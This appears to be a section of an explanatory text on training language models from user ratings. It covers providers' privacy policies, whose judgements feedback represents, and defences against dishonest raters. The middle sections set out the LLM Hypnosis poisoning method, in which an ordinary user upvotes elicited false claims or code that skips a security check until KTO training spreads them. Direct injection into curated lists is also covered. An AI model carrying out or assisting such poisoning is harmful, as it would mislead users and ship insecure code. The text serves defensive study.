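Until 2025, Anthropic restricted training on customers' conversations more than its main competitors did. According to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024), it didn't train on them by default, but it could use those that a customer had rated. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) asked people on its personal plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats and coding sessions. They had until 8 October to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they refuse. The change covered only new or resumed conversations, and Anthropic promises not to use deleted ones in future training.

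Other providers ask for less active agreement. The table compares Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and GitHub's policy for Copilot:

| | Chats on personal plans | After the user rates an answer | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user allows it | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Separate terms |
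| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | No training by default |
| Google | May train on them while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off | Terms may differ |
| GitHub | Has trained on them since April 2026 unless the user opts out | Treats ratings like other data from Copilot | Excluded |

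A thumbs-down may therefore give a company the whole conversation, even when the user has opted out of training. Someone who marks the boiler email "bad" may release the landlord's name and the address of the flat. With Google, the last 24 hours of chats can include uploaded files and content from connected apps. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training?* describes a similar rule for business customers, whose rated conversations the company may store for up to five years. Anthropic shows a notice when someone gives feedback, but many people probably think they are only commenting on one answer.

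To protect this data, Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers read them. But the landlord's name is still in the email, and the landlord hasn't agreed to any of this. Google warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Google relies on consent to use voice recordings for improving its services, but it relies on "legitimate interests" to train on chats. This basis lets a company use data without asking first if its need is genuine and people's own rights don't outweigh it, though people can object afterwards. Google also states that its settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. A company could therefore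 lawfully collect a very large training set from people who never deliberately chose to contribute.

### Whose judgements count

Some preference datasets contain the judgements of very few people. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements for InstructGPT, and fewer than 20 supplied those for the Skywork reward models. Lambert lists basic questions that remain open, such as whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and how many people it takes to represent a population.

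Users are far more numerous, but a log leaves out many of them. It misses the many who never click, and it misses people who opt out unless they rate an answer. The main providers also exclude business customers by default or cover them under separate terms, so a model trained on the remaining logs would learn more about personal use than about work in hospitals, law firms or large software companies. The log also leaves out the views of people who receive emails the product writes but don't use it themselves.

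Researchers can deliberately recruit a more varied group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) highlights PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. PRISM records participants' demographic and cultural backgrounds, so researchers can study which groups disagree and about what. A product log may contain far more judgements but lack this information. Separating feedback from users' identities protects their privacy but makes it harder for the company to check whom the feedback represents.

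KTO's tendency to favor the majority's preferences is a particular problem here because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues warn, public feedback datasets come from groups that don't represent the wider population. They add that models influence what their users like, so a widely used model trained this way could make people's preferences more alike.

The majority in a log may not be a majority of users. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer plain answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, but the second group rates answers twice as often. The log then contains 80 votes for detailed answers for every 60 for plain ones, and KTO would train the model toward the smaller group's preference. Ethayarajh and colleagues also see an opportunity in cheap labels, which make it easier to collect feedback from groups that developers have neglected. But developers would have to seek those people out, since a log contains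 feedback only from people who already use the product.

### Planting a falsehood with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one person's dishonest feedback could change a model for everyone, so a company may not be able to rely on honest users outnumbering dishonest ones. The attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate answers but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. The attacker wrote prompts that made the model give a false answer roughly half the time, and gave it a thumbs-up whenever it did. The false answer had to appear sometimes so that the attacker could reward it, but if it had appeared every time, training would have had nothing to change.

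In the main experiment, the researchers used KTO to train the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. One of the false claims concerned an invented animal. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker wrote the prompts. With fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

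The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Its answers then repeated neither the invented animal nor the fake news, even when the attacker had supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 dishonest examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The attack was more effective with insecure code. After only 200 votes for code that skips a security check, the model left out the check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favor something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

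They also found that the number of dishonest votes mattered more than their share. With 100 dishonest votes among 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Their explanation is that honest feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract the false claim. KTO's tolerance of mislabelled answers wouldn't help much, because KTO discounts a thumbs-up only after other training has made the answer very unlikely, and few honest users ask about an invented animal. On a popular subject, other people's votes might correct the model. A busy product could also collect far more honest votes for every dishonest one than the experiment did, and nobody has tested whether the attack would still work then.

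The format of the feedback may matter. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and pairs, they reported only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but it looks much smaller. Pairs from the same dishonest user still did some damage, and a single comparison can't establish that pairs are safer, because the two methods need different settings to work well.

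### Catching dishonest users

Hillel and colleagues call for better defences and have contacted major providers, but they didn't test any defences themselves. Earlier researchers tested some against cruder attacks. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to the public so it could learn from conversations. Its developers expected some users to be "trolls" who mislabel messages on purpose. They found that judging a user's whole record worked best, since trolls tend to offend repeatedly. When half the users were trolls, a method that combined users' records with checks on individual examples had an error rate of 12%, compared with 5% when everyone was helpful. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) reports similar results, but also failures, particularly against trolls who sent only unsafe messages.

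Checking users' records should catch the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* if it comes from one account, because 200 votes for the same odd claim are easy to spot. But an attacker could spread the votes over many accounts. The check also requires linking votes from the same user, which companies can't do after removing user IDs unless they replace each ID with a random number. Otherwise, they have to filter the votes before removing the IDs.

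Another approach is to ask several people to rate each answer. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) used a statistical method that infers the correct labels from patterns of agreement between raters. It was accurate even when most raters were trolls, provided that the trolls behaved consistently. But an answer in a private chat normally has one reader, and showing it to others creates the privacy problem again. AI filters can read every conversation, but Williams and colleagues found that none worked reliably, even against users who rewarded bad behaviour without meaning any harm.

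A company could also stop people from rating answers to their own prompts. Lambert mentions this as a way to reduce sycophancy, but it would also block the attack, which depends on the same person writing the prompt and rating the answer. However, the company would lose users' main advantage over annotators, which is that they know what their requests were for.

### Annotators and curated lists

A team of paid annotators is harder to infiltrate than a product's user base. An employer knows who the annotators are, can give several of them the same task, and can dismiss anyone whose answers look wrong. But in a team of 20, each person supplies about 5% of the data, a share that no single user of a large product could reach.

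A curated list is the most dangerous to corrupt, because whoever controls it can write the answers as well as the labels. Hillel and colleagues tested this by putting false examples straight into the training data, again as 200 of the 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers, whereas 200 votes from an ordinary user had almost no effect. An attacker would need to access the developer's files or tamper with a public dataset before the developer downloaded it. To guard against this, a developer can record who wrote each example and have a second person read the whole list, which is feasible for a few thousand examples but not for a year of chat logs.
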